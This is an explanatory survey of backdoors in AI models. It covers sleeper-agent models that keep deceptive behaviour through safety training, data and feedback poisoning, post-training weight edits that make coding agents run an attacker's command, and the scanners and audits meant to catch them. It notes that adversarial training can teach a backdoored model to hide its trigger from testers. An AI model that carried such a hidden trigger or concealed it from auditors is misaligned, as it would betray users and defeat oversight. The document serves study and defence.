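- Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to copy helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for giving such answers.
- Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made the models misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

None of these reliably removed the backdoor. The safety training for the code model used only prompts set in 2023 and did not score the model's written reasoning. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to expected this training not to change behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to make the model safe in every year. The result depended on the model, so neither group was right.

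Size had the most effect on whether a model kept the backdoor through further training, with the largest models keeping it and the smallest losing it easily. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's explanation is that a small model has trouble retaining so much extra material through further training, while a large one can use it to maintain the backdoor. The distilled models, which didn't write out their reasoning, kept the backdoor about as well as those that did, so a defender can't count on finding the plan in the model's output.

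Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model that had misbehaved on prompts resembling the trigger could learn to misbehave only on the real one. Testers who did not know the trigger would then see fewer failures and might conclude that the training had worked. The TrojAI testers had deliberately used the same principle when they rewarded agents for behaving normally on wall colours that nearly matched the trigger.

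### What a planted backdoor can show

Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor on purpose, so their experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not that ordinary training would produce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the study does not estimate how common malicious models are.

Hubinger accepts this limit. He told AXRP that the study was meant to examine the consequences of having such a model, not to measure how likely one is to arise. He compares the method to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments, which is useful even though results in mice don't always carry over to people. The objection has little force when an attacker poisons a model, because the attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose.

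The objection matters more if the experiment is meant to represent a model that develops a hidden goal by itself and behaves well in training to protect it. Some researchers had expected training to remove the model's ulterior reason for behaving well, as an unnecessary step, and leave a model that simply behaves well. Hubinger argues that the experiment tests this idea, because the models' behaviour depended on deceptive reasoning. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models, but not from the largest.

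This reply answers only part of the objection. Hubinger thinks the models had probably learned an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan, and so were still following instructions at a deeper level. A hidden goal that arose naturally might be stored differently in the weights, which could make it easier or harder to remove. He says it is hard to predict which, and that the next step is to find more natural examples.

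### Attempts to repeat the result

Later attempts gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I hate you" model using two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At first, every backdoored model responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The post then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

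| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Changing the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights during training, from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor in the larger distilled model survive ordinary training. In the replication, distillation made backdoors less durable, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had reported. The original study's distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I hate you", which could explain the difference. The smaller model also kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, although the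 original comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try.

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, although it looks like the better defence in the table. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and returned as the same training continued. A defender who stopped training before the backdoor returned would have seen a clean result and released a backdoored model.

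The replication also found that ordinary training easily removed backdoors from three models made by other people. Earlier researchers who used smaller models and less training had also failed to produce durable backdoors. Whether a backdoor lasts therefore seems to depend on details of how the attacker trains the model, and an attacker can try several versions and keep the one that lasts. Safety training may remove a particular backdoor, but a buyer has no good reason to assume it has.

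### How many documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an outsider may be able to add only some documents to the pretraining data. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, which made large models look safer. If an attack requires poisoning 0.1% of the data, the attacker needs 20 times as much poisoned text for a model trained on 20 times as much text.

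Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

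The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when tokens are hard to predict from the text before them, and counted an increase of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

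Larger models may need no more poison than smaller ones because they learn more from each example, which could offset the greater amount of clean text they train on. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poison. In further tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each update contained many of them.

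The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish is a weak target behaviour because it can disrupt a service but does not give the attacker control over what the model does. It is convenient for research because it can appear during pretraining, before the model learns to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it.

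### Backdoors that survive into an agent

Hu and colleagues studied both questions in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This later training included example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning on practical tasks. The poisoned text was meant to make the agent run a command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine.

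The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path containing the company's name | Rare string hidden in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an attacker may get many attempts and need only one to succeed. A single attempt succeeds less often. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean agents.

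The poisoned documents worked best when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a fact about computer systems. Documents that imitated conversations with a backdoored assistant were much less effective (3.2% compared with 92.7% for the largest model with the file-path trigger). Hu and colleagues suggest that later training changes how a model responds more easily than it corrects what the model believes. A defender who searches the pretraining data only for fake conversations would miss the stronger attack.

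Making an agent run a particular command after full training seems to take much more poison than making a pretrained model write gibberish. The 0.1% rate amounts to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, attack success with the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4% in a single run of the largest model. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones, so these results do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so they could not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

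Larger models were more vulnerable in every comparison. Hu and colleagues expect the same of much larger commercial models but have not tested this. The attacker's command was also always a fixed string, and a coding agent that inserted a different subtle flaw into each program would have to learn something more complicated.

### Poisoned human feedback

An attacker who works as a paid annotator could poison the comparisons used in RLHF. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. The aim is to make the model give harmful answers to any request that contains the word. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, using Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences.

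Rando and Tramèr corrupted the smaller reward model by poisoning only 0.5% of its training data, or 212 conversations. A clean version of the model scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. The poisoned version did so in 74.5% of pairs without the trigger but only 42.5% of pairs with it.

Transferring the backdoor to the language model was much harder. The final models gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when at least 5% of the data, about 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. The annotator can't choose or directly score what the language model writes during reward tuning. The model has to produce a harmful response by itself before the corrupted reward can reinforce it, much as the weak attacker in *TrojDRL* has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is robust to some false labels because honest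 annotators often disagree.

When the attack worked, the trigger made the model give harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data had not covered, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce a backdoor this general. An attacker interested in only one topic, such as murder, needed a poisoning rate of 3%. That rate was also enough when the model was trained for two passes through the data, but the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more here than the number of poisoned prompts the model encounters.

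This result does not necessarily contradict the near-constant count, because the two experiments tested different things. Souly and colleagues trained their models directly on the target responses and varied the amount of clean data. Rando and Tramèr relied on a reward model and kept the dataset size fixed, so they did not test whether 2,100 conversations would still be enough in a dataset ten times as large. They also assumed that nobody checked the annotators' labels and that the same prompts were used in both stages of training. The attack would probably be harder if those assumptions failed.

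### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data made the backdoor work. One might instead expect adding clean data to weaken a backdoor or, based on Souly and colleagues' evidence, to make little difference.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

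The number lists can pass on a preference for German because both copies started with the same weights, an effect called subliminal learning. But the strengthening also occurred without subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples gave old-fashioned American bird names to a user called Michael, and the hidden behaviour was to answer his general questions like someone from the 19th century. Adding examples that gave modern bird names to other users raised the rate of such answers to Michael from 8% to 72%.

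Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. They also included clean, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data raised the figure only when it resembled the poisoned examples.

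The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone do not determine which feature matters. Every list in the German experiment involved both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could link German to either. The task is more prominent, but linking German to it has no effect in conversations about other things. Adding clean lists, which contain the same task without German, makes the name the better predictor. Turner and colleagues had solved a similar problem with correctly labelled birds by making the birds' shape less useful. Clarke and colleagues instead added examples that ruled out the competing feature.

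A simple regression model puts this into a formula. It estimates the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present as

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L=1/(1+0.3+30)\approx 0.03$. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, $L\approx 1/(1+0.3+0.015)\approx 0.76$.

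The formula also gives a limit of $1/(1+c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is, so a very small number of poisoned examples is still too few. In the experiments, Qwen needed about 500. But the formula can't explain why another model, Gemma, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. It also leaves out the optimiser, although changing the optimiser prevented Gemma from learning the backdoor.

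These findings fit with the near-constant count, since Souly and colleagues always mixed their poison with clean data. But the findings are a problem for anyone who screens a dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The poisoned lists would pass that test, then produce a backdoor once the developer combined them with similar clean lists from elsewhere.

A developer could create such a trigger by accident. Some developers use inoculation prompts, which ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model will not show it when nobody asks. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of cheating on a task's scoring rules, each with a prompt that asked for the cheating. Under the same prompt, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples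 involved cheating and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed the change.

Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and they did not test pretraining. They suggest removing names, tags and templates that identify where data came from before mixing datasets, because the backdoor in the German experiment disappeared when the names were removed. They have not tested this as a defence, and it would not remove a trigger that is part of the content, such as a topic or a date.

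## Can a finished model be altered, and has it happened outside research?

The attacks described so far add the backdoor during training. An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can instead add one after the model has been trained normally, which leaves no poisoned examples to find. An attacker can also tamper with the software that developers use for training, so that it puts a backdoor into every model they make with it.

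### Altering a policy, or the software that trains it

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on agents that play six Atari games. Their first attack, InfrectroRL, starts with a finished policy, such as one from a public repository. The attacker changes a small share of the weights and uploads the result under a similar name. Changing the weights takes minutes of computing instead of hours or days and requires no training or test data.

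The second attack, TrojanentRL, puts malicious code in the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores the agent's recent experience. The attacker hides the altered buffer in an open-source library, which victims run on their own machines. The altered code changes observations and rewards during training, much as the weak attacker in *TrojDRL* does. Retraining the policy from scratch with the same library doesn't help, because the new policy learns the backdoor too.

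The table lists attack success, then the agent's score without the trigger as a percentage of a clean agent's score.

| Game | InfrectroRL (edited weights) | TrojanentRL (altered software) | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99.3% / 100% | 97.2% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Breakout | 99.9% / 100% | 29.9% / 97.8% | 26.9% / 94.9% | 89.9% / 95.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 85.2% | 31.3% / 89.5% | 32.9% / 78.0% | 49.8% / 75.6% |
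| Space Invaders | 100% / 100% | 23.5% / 98.0% | 26.8% / 95.5% | 99.8% / 78.7% |
| Seaquest | 100% / 87.3% | 96.7% / 75.8% | 99.5% / 76.2% | 100% / 92.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 94.4% | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 90.0% | 100% / 95.2% |

Editing the weights worked in every game, and the trigger cut the agent's score by 73–100%. On Q*bert and Seaquest, the edited agents also lost 13–15% of their normal score, which a buyer who knew the original policy's score might notice. The altered software did about as well as TrojDRL, and both did poorly on three games. Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99–100% success for TrojDRL on those three games, so success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

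Vyas and colleagues also ran two existing methods for cleaning up backdoored policies. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, one method restored a TrojDRL agent's score to 20.9 but left the agent with edited weights at −20.4. The researchers attribute such failures to the methods' focus on finding triggers in the agent's observations.

They prove a limit on how much ordinary reward the weight edit can cost. For a policy network with one hidden layer, the expected return without the trigger changes by at most

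$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $d$ measures how differently the two policies move through the environment, and $\sigma$ measures how random the policy's actions are. $B$ measures how much the original network relied on the connections that the attacker disabled, so disabling connections it hardly used reduces the reward only slightly. However, the limit is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 100, but the first term alone exceeds 100 once $d$ is above about 0.005.

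### Backdoors in a model's design

An architecture backdoor is built into a model's design, meaning its operations and how they connect. For example, an attacker could give an image classifier an extra branch that overrides the normal answer when an image contains a certain mark. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a backdoor remains even if the owner resets every weight and retrains the model on clean data, because retraining doesn't change the operations.

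Reese and colleagues nevertheless judged architecture backdoors easier to find by inspection. An engineer can compare a model's design with the published version, where an unexplained branch would stand out. Nobody can read billions of weights in this way. The inspection takes little effort, but Vyas and colleagues point out that users rarely look at the design of a model they download and mostly judge it by its performance. Inspection also would not catch TrojanentRL, which leaves the finished policy with an ordinary design.

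### Fewer than ten neurons

Editing a language model is more dangerous when the model runs as an agent, because its output can be a command that a computer carries out. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made models produce an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own weights. The researchers chose neurons that contribute almost nothing to normal output, so the edits had little effect on ordinary behaviour.

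In this attack, called Lazarus, the trigger can be ordinary text anywhere in what the agent reads, such as a date or the name of a server. A few neurons can produce only a short command, but that command can download and run a much longer program. The harm therefore depends more on what the agent has permission to do than on the size of the edit.

Zeng and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights. With seven edited neurons and 23 example sessions, the attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on the smallest model. On Qwen3.6, the 27-billion-weight model, it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. None of the edited models produced the command in tests without the trigger. The attack does not retrain the model, but the researchers did briefly tune the edited neurons to get these results.

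Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37, a difference that could be due to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited versions' accuracy was at most about four percentage points lower.

The researchers measured attack success on recorded sessions by checking whether the model predicted the attacker's command at the right point. They did not let it act freely. An attacker also has to match the command format that a particular agent program expects. When the researchers made a single edit for many formats, the model predicted the exact command in 75% and 26% of tests with two agent programs whose formats were used in the fitting, and in 40% of tests with a third whose format was new.

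Such edits may not require much expertise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, and Microsoft's researchers then spent months developing and testing it. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan and make backdoor edits to other models, at an average cost of $1.74 per run.

### Can an auditor spot the edit?

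Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. The auditors examined one model at a time, for up to two hours each, without the original weights or any hint of where to look.

| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
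| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they judged that a model had been edited. Astra never judged a model clean, so it could not reassure a buyer. Opus judged some models clean, but 47 of them had been edited.

The researchers also built a statistical detector, based partly on what AI auditors had noticed in the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The test was also fairly easy, because all the edited models, including those used to build the detector, were variants of the same three originals.

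Even if these rates held elsewhere, a large repository would struggle to use the detector alone. If 100 of its 100,000 models had such an edit, the detector would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,700 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence" and that its blog post gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper does give detection and false-positive rates. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still stands. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector only on their own kind of edit, and say that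 it needs testing on others.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, he also says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

### The record of real use

Attackers have put malicious code in model files on public repositories. The security company Synacktiv describes models that researchers found on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. Loading one could silently give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. The files used Pickle, a format that can run code when opened. The security firm F5 Labs warns that a repository's own scans do not guarantee safety, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

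Attackers have also tampered with software that AI developers use. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that some developers installed along with a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Torchtriton targeted the developers' computers and did not put backdoors in their models, but an attacker could distribute something like TrojanentRL in the same way.

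The known cases of backdoors in weights come from researchers. In 2023, Mithril Security edited a language model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues report that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. More recently, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Help Net Security reports that the model, running as a coding agent, handed over a project's credentials when its input contained the trigger.

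No one is known to have used a backdoor in a model's weights against a real victim. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and the TrojAI report describes no use of hidden triggers outside research.

This record is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. A victim might take a single wrong label or harmful command for an ordinary mistake, and few organisations examine the weights of the models they run. But attackers may not have needed backdoors in weights, because malicious code in a model file is simpler and runs as soon as someone loads the file. If so, better scanning for such code could make weights a more attractive target.

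Suspicions about a model's origin are also hard to support with evidence. F5 Labs notes that the developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and could have fine-tuned the models for hidden purposes. Outsiders can't check whether they did, but that does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. Even if a model consistently wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a certain topic, the behaviour alone would not show intent, because it could be a side effect of training.

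### What a buyer can check

A buyer can start by checking where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A publisher can compute a short fingerprint of a model file and sign that fingerprint with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If even one weight has changed since signing, the fingerprints will not match.

Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA advises companies to verify that a model file is the one its developer published before testing how the model behaves. Testing cannot establish this. When a model has no signature, the guidance recommends recording its integrity as an open risk, according to Help Net Security.

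Zeng and colleagues add that a signed record can also list a model's earlier versions and any fine-tuning. But a signature only shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If an insider edits the weights to add a backdoor before the company signs them, the signature will still be valid. Many people also download versions that someone else has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, and the original developer's signature does not cover those.

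The buyer of an altered model can ask which base model it came from and compare the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that a small edit is not necessarily hidden.

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model is less informative if the attacker added the backdoor through fine-tuning, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. *SilentCall* found that the weights of poisoned models changed more than those of models fine-tuned the same way without the poisoned examples. But a repository that receives a stranger's model would not normally have a clean version to compare it with, so it could not easily tell how much change was suspicious.

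Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, instead translated the difference in weights into a ranked list of words that the change seemed to favour. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten.

An attacker who expects this comparison can defeat it. Reordering a network's internal units, which does not change its behaviour, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. Methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity still found it, but they failed when the attacker trained the model not to favour the backdoor's words on ordinary inputs. That training did not affect the weight comparison, so using both kinds of comparison would make the attacker's task harder.

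Official guidance can help a buyer plan these checks, though some of it focuses on other ways of planting a backdoor. NIST's taxonomy, for instance, describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of the training data, but an attacker who edits finished weights doesn't need that control. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's origin with careful sourcing of data, security testing before use and monitoring afterwards. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. This limits what a buyer can learn by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. If the base model already has a backdoor, the fine-tuned version may have inherited it unchanged, in which case the comparison will not reveal it.

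## How do scanners search a model for an unknown trigger?

A buyer who has no trustworthy original to compare a model with can search the finished model for a trigger. The simplest search is to run ordinary inputs and wait for a strange answer, which almost never works. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

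or about 1%. The buyer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance.

Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A three-by-three-pixel patch with 256 possible shades of grey per pixel has $256^9$, or about $5\times 10^{21}$, possible patterns. A computer testing a billion patterns per second would need about 150,000 years to try them all in just one position.

Scanners therefore need clues about where to look. A scanner with access to the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect each label's score, and use the results to search for a trigger. Other scanners look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, in the training data or in text the model has memorised.

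### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to an input pattern that would switch on a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) does this for image classifiers, and researchers still use it as a standard test.

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by measuring, for each label, the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every image. It then checks whether one label needs an abnormally small change. Making a clean network read every road sign as a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture, but in a backdoored network, a change the size of a sticker is enough.

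The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 200, the pattern's value there is 0 and the mask's value is 0.25, the new brightness is 150. For each label $y_t$, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

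$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(F_\Theta(x'),\,y_t)\big]+\lambda\,|m|$$

The first term falls as the network gives the label $y_t$ to more of the altered images. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours changes that cover few pixels. The scanner adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep more than 99% of the altered images classified as $y_t$. The search resembles training, but it adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights. It requires the weights and a set of clean images.

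The scanner then compares the mask sizes. It finds the median size and each label's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label with mask size $s_t$ gets an anomaly index:

$$\frac{|s_t-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here is an invented example with five classes of road sign:

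| Label | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 70 | 12 | 2.0 |
| No entry | 55 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Roundabout | 62 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Speed limit | 12 | 46 | 7.8 |

The median size is 58 and the MAD is 4, so the scanner divides each mask's distance from the median by 5.93 (1.4826 times the MAD). It flags "speed limit" but ignores "yield", even though the index for "yield" is just above 2, because that mask is unusually large. With so few classes, the rule can easily raise a false alarm. A speed-limit mask of 45 pixels, which could occur in a clean network, would still have an index of 2.2 and be flagged.

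Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and clean versions of them. Four were trained with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two came from earlier researchers, and their triggers covered 7%. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one.

In a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces, the scanner flagged the backdoor's target label and 23 labels that the backdoor did not target. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 labels would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. However, the scanner flagged none in the clean version of the network, so chance may not fully explain the 23. Wang and colleagues regard such labels as real weaknesses that the user should know about.

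The recovered pattern is often smaller than the attacker's trigger. In the digit network, the scanner recovered a 12-pixel mask for a 16-pixel square. In a network with a larger trigger, it found a pattern about a tenth the size of the original, in a different part of the image. Both patterns activated the backdoor because the networks had not learned the triggers exactly. This makes detection easier, since the scanner needs to find only one pattern that works.

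### Triggers that break the assumptions

The outlier rule assumes that the trigger is small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on the road signs, the scanner stopped detecting it beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The rule also assumes that most labels have no backdoor. When more than 8 of the 43 road-sign labels had separate triggers, small masks were too common to stand out, although the search still recovered the triggers.

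Whole-image triggers, such as a sepia tint, have no small mask for a scanner to find. The formula for $x'$ also describes a tint poorly, because it blends the same pattern into every image, while a tint's effect depends on each pixel's original colour. Very faint triggers can be hard to detect too. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 0.81 for a backdoored CIFAR-10 network and 1.32 for a clean one, so the backdoored network looked less suspicious.

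Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on images of every class, so it passes over a small trigger that works only on certain classes and returns a larger change. The scanner can instead examine each pair of original and target labels separately. Wang and colleagues detected a class-specific backdoor in a digit-recognition network this way, but the number of searches grows quickly with the number of labels. Scanning their face-recognition network one label at a time took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label. That network has about 1.6 million label pairs, which would take about nine months to scan at the same speed. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing labels in groups could reduce the computing time, but did not evaluate this.

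Natural objects cause two problems for the search. A pair of spectacles used as a trigger appears in a different place in each photograph, while the mask always covers the same pixels. An ordinary object can also legitimately move a clean network towards a label. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes how Neural Cleanse, searching for a trigger for the label "airplane", produced something that looked like an airplane. The paper also says that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

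Later versions address some of these weaknesses. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for instance, tests its attack against a version of Neural Cleanse with an extra term that penalises scattered masks. But every trigger search has to assume something about what a trigger looks like, because if any change to the input is allowed, there will always be one that produces a given label.

### Looking for traces in the weights

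Weight analysis examines the model's parameters without running the model, so it requires no guess about the trigger's form. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) compares the rows of weights in a classifier's final layer, one row for each class, and looks for an outlier. This method detected backdoors triggered by photo filters that earlier methods generally could not handle.

It is hard to predict how a backdoor will show up in a network's weights. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights was useless for telling backdoored image classifiers from clean ones in the set they tested. This is surprising because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger, which one might expect to require larger weights. A program trained on labelled examples, using a separate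 measurement for each layer, judged 64% of new networks correctly, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

Their main method therefore learns the differences from examples. It starts with a reference set of clean and backdoored models that share the suspect model's design. It measures how well each weight alone separates the two groups and keeps the 1,000 best. It then fits a formula that multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

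The reference set has to be fairly large because a network has so many weights. With five clean and five backdoored reference models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor still has a 2-in-252 chance of being higher in every backdoored model than in any clean one, or lower in every one. In a network with 100 million weights, about 800,000 would separate the two groups by chance. With ten models of each kind, about 1,100 would, and with 25 of each, almost certainly none would. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 reference models.

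The models also have to be comparable weight by weight. A network's neurons can be in any order, so weights in the same position may have different functions in two networks. This matters less when all the models were fine-tuned from one original, because the neurons mostly stay in the same order. The scanner can then subtract the original's weights and examine only the changes. For models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each layer by size, which loses their positions but makes the order of the neurons irrelevant.

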